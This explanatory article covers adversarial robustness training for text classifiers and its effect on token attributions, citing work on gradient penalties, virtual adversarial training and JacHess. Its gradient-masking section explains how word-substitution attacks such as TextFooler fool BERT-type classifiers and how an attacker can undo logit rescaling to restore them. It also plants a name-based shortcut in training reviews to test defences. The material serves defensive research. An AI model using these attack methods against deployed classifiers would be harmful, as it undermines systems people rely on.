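# Adversarial robustness methods for text classifiers and their effect on explanations

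## What are a text classifier, an adversarial example and a token attribution?

Adversarial robustness methods train a classifier so that small hostile changes to its input don't change its answer. Researchers first studied such changes in images and then in text, where the smallest edit is a different character or word. People who use text classifiers often want a reason for the answer, usually the words that mattered most. Robustness training changes the classifier that those reasons describe, so it may change the reasons too.

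A text classifier assigns one or more labels to a piece of text. It might sort film reviews into positive and negative, news stories by topic, or hospital notes by diagnosis code. For example, the true label of the film review "This is a wonderful film!" is positive.

### From words to probabilities

The classifier first cuts the review into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. This review has six: "This", "is", "a", "wonderful", "film" and "!". The classifier then replaces each token with its embedding, a row of numbers from a table that has one row for every token in the model's vocabulary. The rest of the network turns the six embeddings into one score per class, and a final step (the softmax) converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The film-review classifier in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (Miyato, Dai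 and Goodfellow, 2016) had 256 numbers in each embedding and used a recurrent network to turn the embeddings into scores. Most later work instead uses BERT, a pre-trained language model that developers adapt to a task by further training. Suppose the output for this review is 0.95 for positive and 0.05 for negative.

The cross-entropy loss is the usual measure of a classifier's error during training. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. For the review above, the loss is −ln 0.95, or about 0.05. If the classifier had given the correct label a probability of only 0.05, the loss would be about 3.0. Training adjusts the network's weights step by step to reduce the average loss.

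The calculus behind those adjustments also applies to the input. The gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding of "film" is a list of 256 numbers, one for each coordinate. Each number is the rate at which the loss would rise if that coordinate increased slightly while everything else stayed fixed. The gradient points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. If the gradient is long, a tiny shift of the embedding in that direction raises the loss a great deal.

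### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, without changing its true label, so that the classifier mislabels it. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (Li, He and colleagues, 2023) writes the altered input as $x_{adv} = x + \epsilon$, where the classifier $f$ labels the original correctly, $f(x) = y$, but the altered version incorrectly, $f(x_{adv}) \neq y$.

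In images, $\epsilon$ can be too faint to see, but a reader can always tell two different strings apart. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) therefore defines a successful adversarial example as a change that fools the model and satisfies a set of linguistic constraints. Depending on the use, these constraints cover meaning, grammar, the number of characters changed and whether a reader would suspect tampering. In one of the paper's examples, a review tells readers to skip the film and buy the soundtrack. A BERT classifier correctly labelled the review negative, but changing "film" to "films" flipped the label to positive.

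Attacks can easily break the constraints on adversarial examples, such as the requirement to preserve meaning. Morris and colleagues asked people to rate how well altered reviews kept their meaning on a scale from 1 to 5, with 4 as the passing score. The output of TextFooler, a widely used synonym-swapping attack, averaged 3.28, and that of an older attack averaged 2.70. In one example, TextFooler changed "A grating, emaciated flick" to "A grates, lanky flick". When the team tightened the constraints to match human judgement, TextFooler's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. How fragile a classifier appears therefore depends a good deal on how strictly the tester requires altered text to keep its meaning.

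Attackers can also misspell words or paraphrase whole sentences, but spelling correction undoes many misspellings, and paraphrases often change the meaning (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026, *S-GBT*). Most defences therefore address word substitution. The standard formal version gives each word $w_i$ a synonym set $S(w_i)$, made up of its nearest neighbours within a fixed distance in embedding space, and lets the attacker choose any combination of replacements. A classifier is robust on a review if it gives every combination the same correct label. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the length of the review. With eight synonyms for each of its five words, "This is a wonderful film!" has 9⁵, or 59,049, versions, counting the original, and reviews in IMDB, a standard film-review dataset, average 239 words. *S-GBT* cites recent evidence that large language models used as classifiers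 are also vulnerable to adversarial changes.

Many defences shift word embeddings instead of searching through words. A word is a choice from a list, so it can't be changed by a tiny amount, but its embedding can. Adding a small vector to the embedding of "film" gives a nearby point in the 256-dimensional space, and the gradient shows which small vector does the most harm. That point usually lies between words. Miyato and colleagues noted in 2016 that the shifted embedding "does not map to any word" and that an attacker presumably cannot reach the embedding layer, so they offered their method as a way to improve generalisation, not as a defence. Replacing "film" with "movie" also moves the embedding, but the distance and destination are fixed, and the new point may be well outside the small region that the training covered. An attacker who swaps several words makes several such moves at once.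 Stability under tiny shifts may still help against word swaps, but the definitions don't guarantee it.

The literature uses "smoothing" for several unrelated things. Label smoothing softens the training targets, for example from 1 and 0 to 0.9 and 0.1. SmoothGrad averages an explanation over noisy copies of the input. Randomized smoothing classifies many randomly altered copies of a text and takes a majority vote, which sometimes makes it possible to prove that no permitted attack will succeed. Adversarial smoothing, the subject here, is a training method that penalises the largest change in the predicted probabilities that any small shift of the embeddings can cause. The idea goes back to the "local distributional smoothness" of *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2015). This measure compares the model's predictions at a point with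 its predictions nearby, so it needs no true label. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) developed the idea further, and *SMART* (2019) applied the same kind of penalty to fine-tuning pre-trained language models, under the name "smoothness-inducing adversarial regularization".

### Token attributions

A token attribution gives every token a score for how much it contributed to a prediction. For the example review, the attribution is a list of six numbers, which software often displays as a heat map over the text. The many methods for computing these scores frequently give different results.

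Gradient times input multiplies each coordinate of a token's embedding by the gradient of the predicted class's output (not of the loss) with respect to that coordinate, then combines the products into one number per token. It takes little compute, but it fails where the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a one-variable function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the method assigns $x$ an attribution of zero, although $x$ alone raised the output.

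Integrated gradients, their remedy, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$. For text the baseline can be a vector of zeros. The score for coordinate $i$ is

$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

where $F$ is the model's output for the class in question. In the flat-function case, with the baseline at 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the integral is 0.5 and the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the full credit. The scores always sum to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, a property called completeness. If the classifier gave the zero baseline 0.50 for positive, the scores for the example review would sum to 0.45. Sundararajan and colleagues derived the method from axioms like this one,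 and later work has found further sets of axioms that lead to it. Even so, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, each derivation fixes the class of methods and the path in advance, so the result still rests on choices.

DeepLift also starts from a reference input, but compares activations instead of integrating gradients. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) compute the difference between each neuron's activation on the input and on the reference, then propagate these differences back to the tokens in a single backward pass. The tokens' contributions sum to the difference in output, and a token can have a nonzero contribution even where the gradient is zero. Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLift can give the same token different scores in two networks that compute the same function.

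Attention weights are non-negative numbers, summing to 1, that a layer of the model uses to mix the representations of the tokens. Reading them as importance scores takes no extra computation, and for some years many papers did so. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested this practice by zeroing weights from the largest down until the classifier changed its decision. They found that other rankings often changed the decision with fewer removals. One problem with using the weights as importance scores is that earlier layers have already mixed the tokens, so the vector at the position of "!" may carry information about "wonderful".

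Scaled attention multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight. A token ranks high only if its attention weight is large and the output is sensitive to that weight. Serrano and Smith found that decisions usually flipped after far fewer removals when the removals followed this ranking than when they followed attention alone.

LIME (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016, *Why Should I Trust You?*) treats the classifier as a black box. It deletes words from the text at random, records the classifier's prediction for each altered text, and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to texts closer to the original. Each word's coefficient in the linear model is its attribution score.

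### Faithful, plausible and stable

Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. The words that drove one of its predictions included "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The explanation was useful because it accurately showed that the model relied on words with no sensible connection to either topic.

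Suppose something similar happened to the film-review classifier. Nearly every positive review in its training data ended with an exclamation mark, so the classifier learned to rely on the mark. The probabilities below are made up for illustration.

| Text given to the classifier | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| This is a wonderful film! | 0.95 |
| This is a wonderful film | 0.40 |
| This is a film! | 0.93 |
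| ! | 0.90 |
| wonderful | 0.55 |

An attribution that highlights "wonderful" is plausible because a person would regard that word as evidence, but it is not faithful because the classifier hardly used it. An attribution that highlights "!" is faithful, but most readers would find it implausible. A stable attribution can also be unfaithful. For example, the attribution might still highlight "wonderful" after "film" is changed to "movie" and the prediction stays at 0.95.

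The commonly used definitions of faithfulness and plausibility come from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing people find it. They argue that human judges can measure only plausibility, since anyone who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would not need it. An explanation can also improve users' performance without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with its help, even though the highlights would not reflect the classifier's reasoning.

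Stability is relevant to faithfulness under Jacovi and Goldberg's prediction assumption, which is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. If that holds, an explanation that changes a lot while the input and output barely change must be unfaithful for at least one of the inputs. A stable explanation is not necessarily faithful, though, and the assumption may be false, because a model can reach the same answer through different reasoning. An attacker may also deliberately search for small input changes that alter the explanation this way. Jacovi and Goldberg wanted researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) still uses their definitions and this graded view.

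### Measuring faithfulness by deletion

Nobody can observe a network's reasoning directly, so most tests of an attribution delete tokens and measure how the output changes. The two standard scores come from *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of texts on which people have marked the evidence for each label. One of them, comprehensiveness, is the fall in the predicted class's probability when the top-ranked tokens are removed, and a higher score is better. With the made-up figures above, an attribution that ranks "!" first scores 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55, while one that ranks "wonderful" first scores 0.95 − 0.93 = 0.02.

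Sufficiency instead keeps only the top-ranked tokens. *ERASER* defines it as the original probability minus the probability on those tokens alone, so lower is better. By this definition, "!" scores 0.05 and "wonderful" scores 0.40. Li and colleagues reverse and rescale the score so that higher is better, so it is easy to misread one paper's table by applying another's conventions.

Both scores depend on how many tokens count as "top". The area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, gets round this by averaging over many cut-offs:

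$$AOPC = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[ f(x) - f(x \text{ without its first } i \text{ tokens in the ranking}) \right]$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens. DeYoung and colleagues set the cut-offs at the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens so that scores are comparable across datasets whose texts differ greatly in length. For a film review of average length in their data (774 tokens), this means removing between about 8 and 387 tokens.

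In their results on those reviews, the more plausible of two attribution methods was the less faithful. For the same BERT-based classifier, attention agreed better than LIME with the evidence that people had marked (0.417 against 0.280 on a measure of overlap), but LIME had higher comprehensiveness (0.187, against 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for random scores).

When tokens are deleted, the output may drop only because the remaining text is unlike anything the network was trained on, as when a film review is reduced to "!". Sundararajan and colleagues had already noticed this weakness with images. AOPC scores also depend on the model as well as the attribution, so Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, warn against using them to compare models.

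## How does an input-gradient penalty make a classifier less sensitive?

An input-gradient penalty adds to the training loss a term that grows with the length of the loss gradient at the input. Training then favours weights for which a small change to the input barely changes the loss. The method is older than the study of adversarial examples. Drucker and Le Cun (1991) presented it as "double backpropagation" in *Improving generalization performance in character recognition*, and a fuller account followed in 1992. They wanted to improve accuracy on new characters.

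In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) revived the method as a defence. They trained small image classifiers on three datasets of digits and letters. When an attacker altered images to fool some other network, the penalised networks kept much more of their accuracy than undefended ones. They remained vulnerable to an attacker who used the penalised networks' own gradients.

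In a pilot study, eleven people labelled altered images of digits. For handwritten digits, they read 16.4% of the images made to fool the penalised network as the attacker's target digit, compared with 2.0% for an ordinary network. They also found the penalised network's mistakes reasonable more often, though the differences were just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07 and 0.08). Ross and Doshi-Velez thought the penalised networks' gradients looked smoother and made more sense as explanations, but they made no quantitative claim about this.

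### From the worst case to the gradient

Let $x$ be all the embeddings of a text joined into one list. For "This is a wonderful film!", with six tokens and 256 numbers each, $x$ has 1,536 coordinates. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss $L$ at $x$. For a small shift $\delta$,

$$L(x + \delta) \approx L(x) + g \cdot \delta$$

If an attacker can choose any shift $\delta$ of length at most $\epsilon$, the product $g \cdot \delta$ is largest when the shift points along the gradient. The worst choice is $\delta = \epsilon g / \|g\|_2$, which raises the loss by about $\epsilon \|g\|_2$. With a gradient of length 0.24 and a radius of 0.1, the rise is about 0.024. Penalising the length of the gradient therefore penalises this worst-case rise, as long as the radius is small.

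Other ways of measuring the shift lead to other norms. If the attacker may move every coordinate by up to $\epsilon$, the worst shift is $\epsilon$ times the sign of each gradient coordinate, and the loss rises by $\epsilon$ times the sum of their absolute values. The fast gradient sign method, one of the attacks Ross and Doshi-Velez used, applies this shift. In general, the loss rises by $\epsilon \|g\|_*$, where the dual norm $\|g\|_*$ is the largest value of $g \cdot \delta$ over all shifts $\delta$ of size 1.

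For text, each token naturally gets its own ball of radius $\epsilon$, since an attacker can swap each word separately. The largest rise in loss is then approximately $\epsilon$ times the sum of the tokens' gradient lengths. A particular swap, such as "film" to "movie", shifts one embedding by a fixed vector $d$ and changes the loss by about $g_{film} \cdot d$, which can't exceed $\|g_{film}\| \, \|d\|$. A shorter gradient lowers this bound for every possible replacement. But this linear approximation ignores curvature, and its error grows roughly with the square of the distance, so it may be poor for a shift as long as a word swap.

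### The training step

With $N$ training texts, labels $y_n$ and weights $\theta$, the objective is

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \left[ L(x_n, y_n; \theta) + \lambda \, \|\nabla_{x} L(x_n, y_n; \theta)\|_2^2 \right]$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. One training step goes as follows:

1. Look up the embeddings, run the network forwards and compute the cross-entropy loss.
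2. Run a backward pass from the loss to the embeddings to get $g$, and keep a record of that calculation.
3. Square the coordinates of $g$, add them up, multiply by $\lambda$ and add the result to the loss.
4. Run a second backward pass from this total to the weights, and update them.

The second pass runs back through the first, so it needs second derivatives, which measure how fast the gradient changes as each weight changes. Ross and Doshi-Velez found that this slightly more than doubled the training time per batch, while adversarial training roughly tripled it. Once trained, the classifier runs as fast as an ordinary one.

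The first-order argument leads to a penalty on the length of the gradient, but double backpropagation penalizes the squared length, which puts more weight on the most sensitive examples. If two reviews have gradient lengths of 0.1 and 1.9, and another two have lengths of 1.0 each, the average length is 1.0 in both pairs, but the average square is 1.81 in the first and 1.0 in the second. The squared penalty also shrinks a gradient less forcefully as it gets shorter, whereas the unsquared penalty acts with the same force at every length above zero and has no derivative at zero. Since $\lambda\|g\|^2$ is the first-order increase in loss from an attack with radius $\lambda\|g\|$, squaring the length amounts to using a larger radius wherever the classifier is already more sensitive.

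In *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, Granziol (2026) uses the squared version of the penalty against data poisoning in image classifiers, partly because its average over the data splits into separate directions of sensitivity. Granziol shows that for a linear model the penalty is equivalent to ordinary weight decay, which penalises large weights. For kernel regression, a mathematical stand-in for very wide networks, Granziol proves that a stronger penalty always reduces the model's capacity to fit its training data, though this does not necessarily lower accuracy on new text.

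### A short gradient at the same distance

A small loss gradient doesn't always mean that the classifier is robust. Consider a two-class linear classifier with score $w \cdot x + b$, and let the margin $m$ be the score with its sign set so that a correct answer is positive. The logistic loss is $\ln(1 + e^{-m})$, and the length of its gradient with respect to the input is

$$\|\nabla_x L\| = \sigma(-m) \, \|w\|, \qquad \sigma(-m) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{m}}$$

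The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is the probability the classifier gives the wrong label. The distance from the input to the decision boundary is $m / \|w\|$. Doubling $w$ and $b$ doubles both the margin and the weight norm, so the boundary does not move.

| Weight norm | Margin | Probability of correct label | Loss | Length of loss gradient | Distance to boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.238 | 1 |
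| 4 | 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.072 | 1 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 0.003 | 1 |

All three classifiers assign the same label to any given input, and a shift slightly longer than 1 is enough to make each of them misclassify the example. Yet the loss and the penalty both fall from row to row, so training can reduce the whole objective without moving the boundary. The first-order formula also no longer describes the attack accurately, because the loss is nearly flat around the example and steep further out. With a weight norm of 4 and a radius of 1, the formula predicts that the loss will rise by 0.072, but it rises by 0.675, to 0.693 at the boundary.

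This works only for examples that the classifier gets right. For an example at distance 1 on the wrong side of the boundary, the first doubling raises the gradient length from 1.76 to 3.93. A few persistent errors in the training set would therefore limit the scale, as would some weight decay. A large pre-trained model that fits a small dataset almost perfectly has few such errors.

The same thing happens in a deep network. Let $z$ be the logits, the class scores before the softmax, and let $J$ be their Jacobian, a table with one row per class and one column per embedding coordinate that holds the slope of each logit. The loss gradient is then

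$$\nabla_x L = J^\top (p - y)$$

where $p$ is the vector of predicted probabilities and $y$ has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. As the classifier becomes certain of the right answer, $p - y$ shrinks towards zero, and the loss gradient shrinks with it even if $J$ is large.

A text classifier's penalty can also fall without any change in its predictions. Doubling every embedding and halving the weights that first act on them, for example, halves the gradient with respect to the embeddings. Miyato and colleagues normalised their embeddings to stop the network from making perturbations insignificant by enlarging the embeddings. Freezing the embedding table also prevents this growth.

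### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a model still has adversarial examples nearby but the signals that attacks use to find them have weakened. Ross and Doshi-Velez found it in distillation, a rival defence that trains one network on the softened outputs of another. On two of their datasets, the distilled networks' gradients were so small that the computer usually rounded them to zero. The attack therefore left the images unchanged, and the networks looked robust until the researchers tested them on images altered to fool a different network.

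Ross and Doshi-Velez's penalised networks resisted attacks made for other networks but failed against attacks on their own gradients, which is the opposite of what masking would cause. They also gave the classes they didn't predict higher probabilities than ordinary networks did, whereas scaling up the logits would have lowered those probabilities. Masking is therefore unlikely to explain the robustness that Ross and Doshi-Velez measured, although it remains a risk wherever confidence can grow freely.

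In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) deliberately produced masking in a text classifier. They fine-tuned DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, on short film reviews, then divided its logits by a small constant called a temperature, which is the same operation as moving down the table above. No prediction changed, but average confidence on ordinary reviews rose from 97.1% to 99.98%. They then ran four standard attacks, three that substitute words and one (DeepWordBug) that alters characters.

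| Attack | Accuracy under attack, original model (%) | After rescaling the logits (%) | After rescaling, when the attacker corrects for it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 31.4 | 37.7 | 31.4 |
| TextFooler | 17.8 | 54.4 | 17.8 |
| PWWS | 20.4 | 59.3 | 20.5 |
| DeepWordBug | 20.1 | 65.6 | 21.6 |

Attacks like these choose their edits by measuring how much each one changes the predicted probability. When nearly every probability is close to 1, the changes are tiny and noisy, which misleads the search. The attacker can correct this by finding the temperature that makes the model's confidence realistic on a set of labelled examples, running the attack on a copy of the model rescaled with that temperature, and giving the resulting texts to the original model.

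A developer can cause the same problem by accident. One adversarial training method from image research normalises gradients, and this step made the text classifier extremely confident. The classifier's accuracy under TextFooler appeared to be 56.5%, but fell to 18.4% once Raina and colleagues corrected the temperature. They didn't test double backpropagation, but its objective can also fall as confidence rises, so a robustness gain on text can't be trusted without the same correction.

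### Penalising the logits instead

A penalty on the Jacobian of the logits closes off this particular escape. In the linear example, the slope of the score is $w$ itself, so doubling the weights doubles the slope and quadruples its square. Cross-entropy still favours a larger margin, while the new penalty favours a gentler slope. The way to improve both is to increase their ratio $m / \|w\|$, which is the distance to the boundary. For a deep network, the corresponding first-order estimate of the distance between the correct class $c$ and a rival class $j$ is

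$$\frac{z_c - z_j}{\|\nabla_x (z_c - z_j)\|_2}$$

*Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida, 2019) reports that penalising the Jacobian increases classification margins and makes networks more robust to corrupted inputs.

Ross and Doshi-Velez left logit penalties to future work, but they tried a related variant that replaces the true label in the penalty with a uniform distribution over the $K$ classes. The gradient then becomes $J^\top(p - 1/K)$, which doesn't vanish when the classifier is confident. In the linear example, this gradient's length rises from 0.76 to 1.93 when the weights double. In their image experiments, however, the variant was slightly less robust than double backpropagation and sometimes destabilised training.

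A classifier can also have a small logit Jacobian without being robust. Halving all the logits halves the Jacobian but leaves the decision boundary in place, although cross-entropy discourages this by penalising low confidence. A network can also be flat at its training examples and steep between them, because the penalty measures the slope only at those examples. Training also has to control the curvature to limit how quickly the slope changes around them.

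### JacHess: slopes and curvature in language models

The JacHess method penalises both quantities. Jukić and Šnajder (2025), in *From Robustness to Improved Generalization and Calibration in Pre-trained Language Models*, apply it to BERT, to three sizes of the OPT language model and to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They penalise the output of every layer of the network, not only the logits, and take derivatives with respect to the token embeddings. The penalty is

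$$\sum_{k} \lambda_k \left( \|J^{(k)}\|_F + \sum_{d \in D_k} \|H^{(k)}_d\|_F \right)$$

Here $J^{(k)}$ is the Jacobian of layer $k$, and $H^{(k)}_d$ is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives, for output dimension $d$ of that layer. The Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The Jacobian's Frobenius norm is at least the largest factor by which the Jacobian can stretch a small shift, so it bounds the worst-case change in the layer's output to first order.

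Writing out these tables for a language model would take too much computation, so the method estimates their norms. It draws a random vector $v$ from a normal distribution, combines the layer's outputs into the single number $v \cdot z$, and computes the gradient of that number with one backward pass. The squared length of this gradient equals $\|J\|_F^2$ on average, because the cross-terms between different outputs cancel out. The method estimates the Hessian norms in a similar way, but only for a small random sample of dimensions in each layer. Sampling about 10 dimensions worked well, but sampling 50 made the models less accurate.

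Neither norm depends on a true label, so JacHess can also use unlabelled text. The best-performing version alternates between ordinary fine-tuning on labelled examples and pure smoothing on 1,000 unlabelled ones. Jukić and Šnajder estimate that this takes about 1.2 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning for a training set of 10,000 examples.

As they added more random noise to Llama 2's embeddings, the JacHess model stayed more accurate than the ordinary one. When they replaced a random 20% of tokens with a marker for an unknown word, Llama 2's average score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, was 0.829 with JacHess and 0.786 without it. But the JacHess models also scored higher on clean text, so the drop from each model's own clean score is a better measure of sensitivity. The table shows that drop in percentage points, calculated from the published scores. The middle column is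 for the logit-only penalty of Hoffman and colleagues.

| Model | No penalty | Logit Jacobian only | JacHess |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 8.1 | 7.3 | 5.4 |
| OPT, 125 million parameters | 8.1 | 6.2 | 3.5 |
| OPT, 6.7 billion parameters | 5.7 | 5.1 | 5.7 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 8.2 | 5.9 | 6.6 |

JacHess clearly reduced the drop in score in the two small models. In the larger OPT model, its advantage came entirely from a higher starting score. In both large models, scores dropped less with the simpler penalty on the logits than with JacHess.

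Overconfidence probably doesn't explain these results, since JacHess brought the models' predicted probabilities closer to their actual accuracy. But both tests use random damage, which is much milder than an attack. In a space of 1,536 dimensions, a random shift changes the loss, to first order, by about 1/39 as much as the worst shift of the same length. Jukić and Šnajder ran no word-substitution attacks, so their results don't show how well JacHess would resist one.

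### Penalising only some tokens

All the penalties so far reduce sensitivity to every token, including those that should matter. If a film-review classifier relies on exclamation marks, a developer might want it to ignore "!" but stay sensitive to "wonderful". *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (Ross, 2018) describes a way to do this, which Ross and colleagues had introduced the year before as "right for the right reasons". An annotator marks each irrelevant part of an input with a 1 and everything else with a 0, and the training objective multiplies the gradient by this mask before squaring it. A mask of all ones penalises the whole gradient, as Drucker and Le Cun did.

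Ross considered and rejected the opposite approach, forcing gradients to be large on relevant features. Even a relevant feature should often have a small gradient when the input is far from the decision boundary, and nobody knows in advance how large the gradient should be.

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) argue in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* that the gradient at a single point is too unreliable for this purpose, so they penalise the largest masked gradient in a region around the example. For images, the region is a ball in which only the masked pixels may change. For text, their strongest version replaces each irrelevant token in turn with whichever word from a list of known irrelevant words makes the gradient largest, then applies the penalty to the altered text.

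To test it, they planted a shortcut in the IMDB film reviews. Every positive training review began with "spielberg" and every negative one with "jonah". The test reviews had one of the two names, chosen at random, in a random position. They trained BERT classifiers with different penalties.

| Training method | Average accuracy (%) | Accuracy on the worst group of reviews (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 50.0 | 0.1 |
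| Masked gradient penalty at the original text | 71.4 | 64.7 |
| Masked penalty, random replacements | 78.2 | 74.0 |
| Masked penalty, worst-case replacements | 86.8 | 83.0 |

Without a penalty, the classifier relied completely on the names. The ordering of the other rows fits the logistic example. The text version penalises the gradient of the loss, and a classifier that has learned the shortcut is confident and correct on the training reviews, so this gradient is small even at "spielberg". Replacing the name with a word that the classifier associates with the opposite label makes the classifier wrong, and the gradient becomes large enough for the penalty to affect. Ghitu and colleagues give a different explanation, based on curvature, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two. The worst-group figures varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of about 20 points for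 the plain masked penalty and 12 for the worst-case version.

Ghitu and colleagues tested the older methods on altered handwritten digits. Accuracy hardly depended on how many training examples had masks, but it fell quickly when weight decay moved away from its tuned value. They suspect that weight decay accounts for much of the success that earlier papers credited to the masks.

A masked penalty on the gradient at "!" tends to lower the score of "!" in a gradient-based heat map even if the classifier still uses "!", because the output may only have levelled off around that input. The planted names allow a more direct check, because a classifier that still relied on them would do badly on test reviews where the name points to the wrong label.

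## How does adversarial smoothing work, and how does it differ from a gradient penalty?

Adversarial smoothing runs the classifier at the original embeddings and again at the nearby point where the prediction differs most, then penalises that difference. An input-gradient penalty runs the classifier only at the original embeddings. The standard form of adversarial smoothing is virtual adversarial training, which Miyato and colleagues first tested on images.

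### Comparing two predictions without a label

The method measures the difference between predictions with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the classes, this is

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_k P_k \ln \frac{P_k}{Q_k}$$

It is zero when the distributions agree and positive otherwise. If a shift lowers the probability of "positive" for "This is a wonderful film!" from 0.95 to 0.80, the divergence is 0.95 ln(0.95/0.80) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.20), or about 0.094. The full training objective is

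$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} L(x_n, y_n; \theta) + \frac{\alpha}{N'} \sum_{m=1}^{N'} D\big(p(\cdot \mid x_m; \hat\theta) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x_m + r_m; \theta)\big)$$

where $r_m$ is the shift of length at most $\epsilon$ that makes the divergence largest. The clean prediction comes from a frozen copy $\hat\theta$ of the current weights, so the penalty pulls the shifted prediction towards the clean one and not the reverse.

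The true label appears only in the first sum, so the second can include unlabelled text. On IMDB, Miyato and colleagues used 50,000 unlabelled reviews alongside the labelled ones. The classifier's own prediction replaces the missing label, which is why the method is called "virtual" adversarial training. If that prediction is wrong, the penalty trains the classifier to give the same wrong answer for nearby inputs. The smoothing term can also outweigh the labels. Miyato and colleagues suspect this is why virtual adversarial training alone did worse than ordinary training on short snippets from Rotten Tomatoes, where they had under 10,000 labelled examples and millions of unlabelled ones.

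### Finding the worst shift

Adversarial training can find a harmful direction from one gradient of the loss. Smoothing can't do this, because the divergence is zero at zero shift and never negative, so its gradient there is zero. For a small shift $r$ the leading term is quadratic:

$$D(r) \approx \tfrac{1}{2} r^\top H r$$

Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the divergence with respect to the shift. Among all shifts of length $\epsilon$, the worst one lies along the top eigenvector of $H$, the direction that $H$ stretches most. The divergence there is about $\tfrac{1}{2}\epsilon^2\lambda_1$, where the eigenvalue $\lambda_1$ is the factor by which $H$ stretches that eigenvector.

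For the six-token review, $H$ has about 2.4 million entries. Power iteration finds the top eigenvector without writing them out. It multiplies a random vector by $H$ again and again, rescaling each time, and the vector turns towards the top eigenvector. One backward pass supplies each product, because the gradient of the divergence at a tiny shift $\xi d$ is approximately $\xi H d$. A training step therefore goes as follows:

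1. Run the classifier on the review and store its prediction.
2. Draw a random direction $d$, shift the embeddings by $\xi d$ and compute the divergence from the stored prediction.
3. Run a backward pass to the embeddings, rescale the gradient to length 1 and use it as the new $d$. Do steps 2 and 3 $K$ times in all, without drawing a new random direction.
4. Shift the original embeddings by $\epsilon d$, run the classifier again and compute the divergence.
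5. Add $\alpha$ times this divergence to the cross-entropy loss and update the weights, treating the shift as a constant.

This takes $K + 2$ rounds of backpropagation. In image experiments, Miyato and colleagues saw no notable improvement from raising $K$ above 1, so training needed at most three times the usual computation. They inferred that the top eigenvalue was much larger than the next one, but warned that this might not hold for other data and models. They kept $\alpha$ at 1 and tuned only $\epsilon$, because at small radii the penalty depends only on the product $\alpha\epsilon^2$.

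### The logit slopes inside H

With $J$ again standing for the Jacobian of the logits,

$$H = J^\top \big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - p p^\top\big) J$$

The middle factor depends only on the predicted probabilities, and $J$ contains only slopes. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) derives the corresponding formula for language models and notes that it is exact. The network's own curvature does not appear in the formula because the divergence has zero gradient at the original input. At a very small radius, adversarial smoothing is therefore a penalty on the slopes of the logits, weighted by the classifier's uncertainty. Curvature matters only when the radius is large enough for the slopes to change within it. JacHess, by contrast, penalises second derivatives of the network directly.

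There is also a close link to double backpropagation. As *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric* (2018) explains, $H$ is the Fisher information of the input:

$$H = \sum_k p_k \, (\nabla_x \ln p_k)(\nabla_x \ln p_k)^\top$$

Each $\nabla_x \ln p_k$ is the negative of the loss gradient for label $k$. The trace of $H$ (the sum of its diagonal entries) is therefore the average squared length of the loss gradient when labels are drawn from the classifier's predicted distribution. *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Suppressing the Largest Eigenvalue* (2019) penalises this trace, which is never smaller than the largest eigenvalue. Double backpropagation uses the loss gradient for the true label instead.

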